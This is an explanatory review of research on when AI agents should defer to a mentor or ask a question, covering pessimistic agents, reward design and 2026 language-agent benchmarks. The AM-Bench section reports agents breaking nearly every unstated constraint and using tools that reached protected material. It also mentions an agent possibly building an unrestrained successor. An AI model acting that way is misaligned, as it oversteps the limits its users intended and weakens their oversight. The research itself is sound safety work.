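Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible world models. A world model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions. At each step, the agent collects its most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

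Suppose a machine has an unfamiliar button, and values run from 0 to 1.

| World model | Probability | Press the button | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button speeds up the machine | 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The button does very little | 8% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The button wrecks the machine | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first two models. The worst case for pressing the button is then 0.7, so the agent presses it. With β = 0.99, the agent considers all three models and does not press it.

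The agent also decides at each step whether to let the mentor act. It samples one world model and one possible mentor policy from its posteriors. If that policy's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over whenever the best worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event unless the mentor has caused it first. The proof pairs the true world model with a copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, every observation fits both models equally well, so the copy never loses probability relative to the original. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers, and any action that causes the event has a worst-case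 value of zero.

The chance that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w. If w is 1% and the copy is 1,000 times less probable than the original, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help. If that raised the true model's probability to 50%, a β of 0.999995 would do.

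The main attraction of this result is that the designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the agent's models must be able to recognise it within their limits on computing time and memory. The true world and the mentor's policy must also be among the possibilities the agent considers, and real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. The guarantee covers only first occurrences, so once the mentor has caused an event, the agent could cause it again.

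Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1 point, and tails, worth half a point. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for this learning, and their agent is practical to compute only with very simple world models.

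*Safety cases for Pessimism*, an informal post, describes the main weakness of this kind of agent. If there is a plausible account of how each action could end badly, the agent can't act. Giving the agent evidence that some courses of action have turned out fine makes those accounts less plausible.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler version. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new but could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent expects the maximum reward of 1 in all other cases, this happens once the probability of getting −L forever reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999.

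The agent avoids being the first to cause any event that a short enough computer program can recognise. Each extra bit in that program doubles the required L, so ten more bits multiply it by about 1,000.

This agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn from what the mentor does. These periods slowly become rare. On the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, with a discount factor of 0.99, they would take up about 70% of the agent's time around step one million and about 4% around step one trillion.

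Like its predecessor, the agent can't be computed exactly. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so if no mentor can reach some level of performance, the agent may be unable to reach it either. Another unsolved problem, which Ebtekar and Cohen mention, is that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

### Similar situations and the rate of questions

A less demanding way to decide when to ask is to measure how much the present situation resembles earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that aims to avoid any irreparable mistake. A good average isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without such a mistake. The agent never observes how risky an action was and learns only from what a mentor does when asked.

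These agents rely on the assumption of *local generalisation*, that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss from reusing the action is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Suppose a doctor has told the agent that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray needs no biopsy, and the constant is 0.01 per millimetre. Giving the same answer for a 3.1 mm spot then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. If the danger rises sharply at 3 mm, the distance has to be measured in a way that puts the two spots far apart.

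Even with this assumption, an agent that asks less and less often can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections.

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples, such as "biopsy every spot above a certain size". Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case:

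1. It keeps a weight on each candidate rule, and one of the rules proposes an action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar, and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time and uses the answers to update the weights.

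The agent makes few mistakes because it learns the rule, and each mistake is small because it asks about unfamiliar situations. As the run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes purpose if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

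The 2025 paper shows that the same kind of agent also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor, even when some states are impossible to leave. Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension, making the run 1,000 times as long lowers the bound on the share of steps with a question by 82%. With ten dimensions it falls by 27%, and with 100 dimensions by only 3%. A new case can differ from the old ones in so many ways that it seldom lies close to any of them. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions.

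The algorithm also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. A mentor may not always be available either. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with an expert during training but must later decide when to consult one, with a penalty for consulting.

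### Choosing the most informative question

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks what to do in its current situation. An agent can also ask in advance about the values behind many future choices. *Active Inverse Reward Design* describes a program that does this by asking a designer to choose between reward functions.

In its main example, Alice adjusts the reward for a flight-booking agent until the agent picks the right flight from a list, a $7 nonstop. She would also pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to say so because the agent never wrongly chose an overnight flight during testing. The agent later buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want. Inferring her values from the finished reward would leave the weight on overnight flights uncertain, so the program asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that selects a $6 overnight flight and one that selects an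 $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price.

The finished reward gave no information about how the two flights compare, because neither was her favourite on the original list. Choosing the best of five reward functions has only five possible results, while asking enough questions about pairs can identify the right order out of 120.

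The program picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

Suppose the program considers two reward functions equally probable and can't predict Alice's answer to either of two questions, so each answer starts with one bit of uncertainty. For the first question, the reward functions assign 95% probability to opposite answers. Knowing the true reward function would reduce the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, so Alice's answer would provide 0.71 bits of information about which reward function is true. For the second question, she would answer at random under either reward function, so her answer would provide no information.

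Long lists of reward functions are hard to compare, so the program can also ask Alice to set the weights of one or a few features while it holds the others fixed. For example, she could move a slider for the weight on overnight flights and see which flight the agent would choose.

The experiments used simulated designers who sometimes made mistakes. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and another was to move around a grid towards "hot" objects and away from "cold" ones. After each of 20 questions, the program used its average estimate of the reward to plan in new environments. Even randomly chosen small questions led to better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and actively chosen ones did much better than random ones. Larger questions worked better at the start, when the program still had to learn roughly what the designer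 wanted.

Another test shows how a program can stop asking too soon. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but one version of the program assumed that each feature contributed separately. Its uncertainty became low, but it performed badly in new environments. The version that allowed for combinations did well, even though it never asked about them.

Better questions don't solve the lava problem, because Alice's choices still provide no information about a feature absent from the training environment. The paper suggests actively designing the training environments as well as the questions.

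### Language agents with incomplete instructions

Language agents can ask questions in ordinary words, so they don't need a special channel to a mentor. Several tests from 2026 measured whether they ask when their instructions leave something out.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Each gap was a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. For example, one database task was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with no definition of how short a quick one is. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information only when asked about one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three tries.

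| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Database gaps resolved | Programming, all information given | Programming, agent must ask | Programming gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

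By design, an agent could hardly ever pass a task without resolving every gap, so the share of gaps resolved is a better guide than the pass rate to how often agents asked the right question. The GPT models seldom asked and tended to start work based on a guess. Gemini found more of the database gaps, but only 36% of its questions there were relevant.

Many gaps became visible only once work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, and 11% when it could only read the tasks. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for finding gaps while asking few irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases.

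Agents that do ask questions may ask them late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks each, drawn from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's sessions and halfway through Claude's. A question at that point can still improve a report, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email to the wrong person.

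What the instructions leave out also matters. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, the context or the constraints from 48 tasks. Context includes details such as which data source to use, and constraints include which files the agent may open. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs across the complete and ambiguous versions of the tasks. Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate of what would have happened if the agents that asked had received full information.

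| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often got stuck and asked when they had no goal. Missing constraints didn't stop them from working, so they finished as often as usual but broke nearly every unstated rule. The gain of only 3.2 points implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs without constraints, if the tasks they asked about were as easy as the others.

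The 4.7% result shows that these agents usually treated silence about what they may do as permission. It doesn't measure disobedience, since the agents had no way to know some of the rules. The tasks also included tools that gave access to protected material, so it was always possible to break a rule. When the instructions mentioned the restrictions but left their scope unclear, agents kept to them in 46.6% of runs.

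How often an agent asks also depends on the harness. Across the incomplete and ambiguous tasks, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The differences between models were smaller. An engineer who picks a harness for other reasons may therefore also be changing how often the agent asks before acting.

### Interruptions and unreliable answers

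Asking takes somebody's time, and too many questions can make the answers worse. For the household robot with the box of old papers, asking was worth 9 points and throwing the box out without asking was worth 1, because the owner knew which papers mattered. If the owner is tired of questions and says yes without looking, the robot will throw out the letters just as often as if it had never asked, so asking is worth only 1 point minus the penalty for interrupting.

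One remedy is for the agent to predict whether help would be useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that learned to estimate how well it could manage alone and how much a person's intervention would add. In a study with real users, the robot explored better and reduced its supervisors' workload.

A mentor may also be unable to judge what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise the steps that lead to a complicated disaster, even if they can be trusted not to stumble into one themselves. Their agent therefore has the mentor choose the action, so the mentor only needs to know something safe to do. When a language agent shows its user a long command and asks for permission, the user has the harder task of understanding what the command will do.

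The wording of a question can influence the answer, especially if people construct their preferences on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue they often do. "Shall I delete the old backups to free up space?" suggests a solution, while "How should I free up space?" leaves room for others. Alice's choice between two reward functions is also forced, so the program will treat her pick as evidence of a ranking even if she was torn.

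Tests of language agents leave out cases where the user has no answer. Trinh et al. accepted a gap only if it had a single correct resolution, so their simulated colleague could always answer a good question. A real user may never have thought about the matter or may have found the options incomparable. The agent must still act, wait or leave things alone, so it needs another default for when the user says "I don't know".
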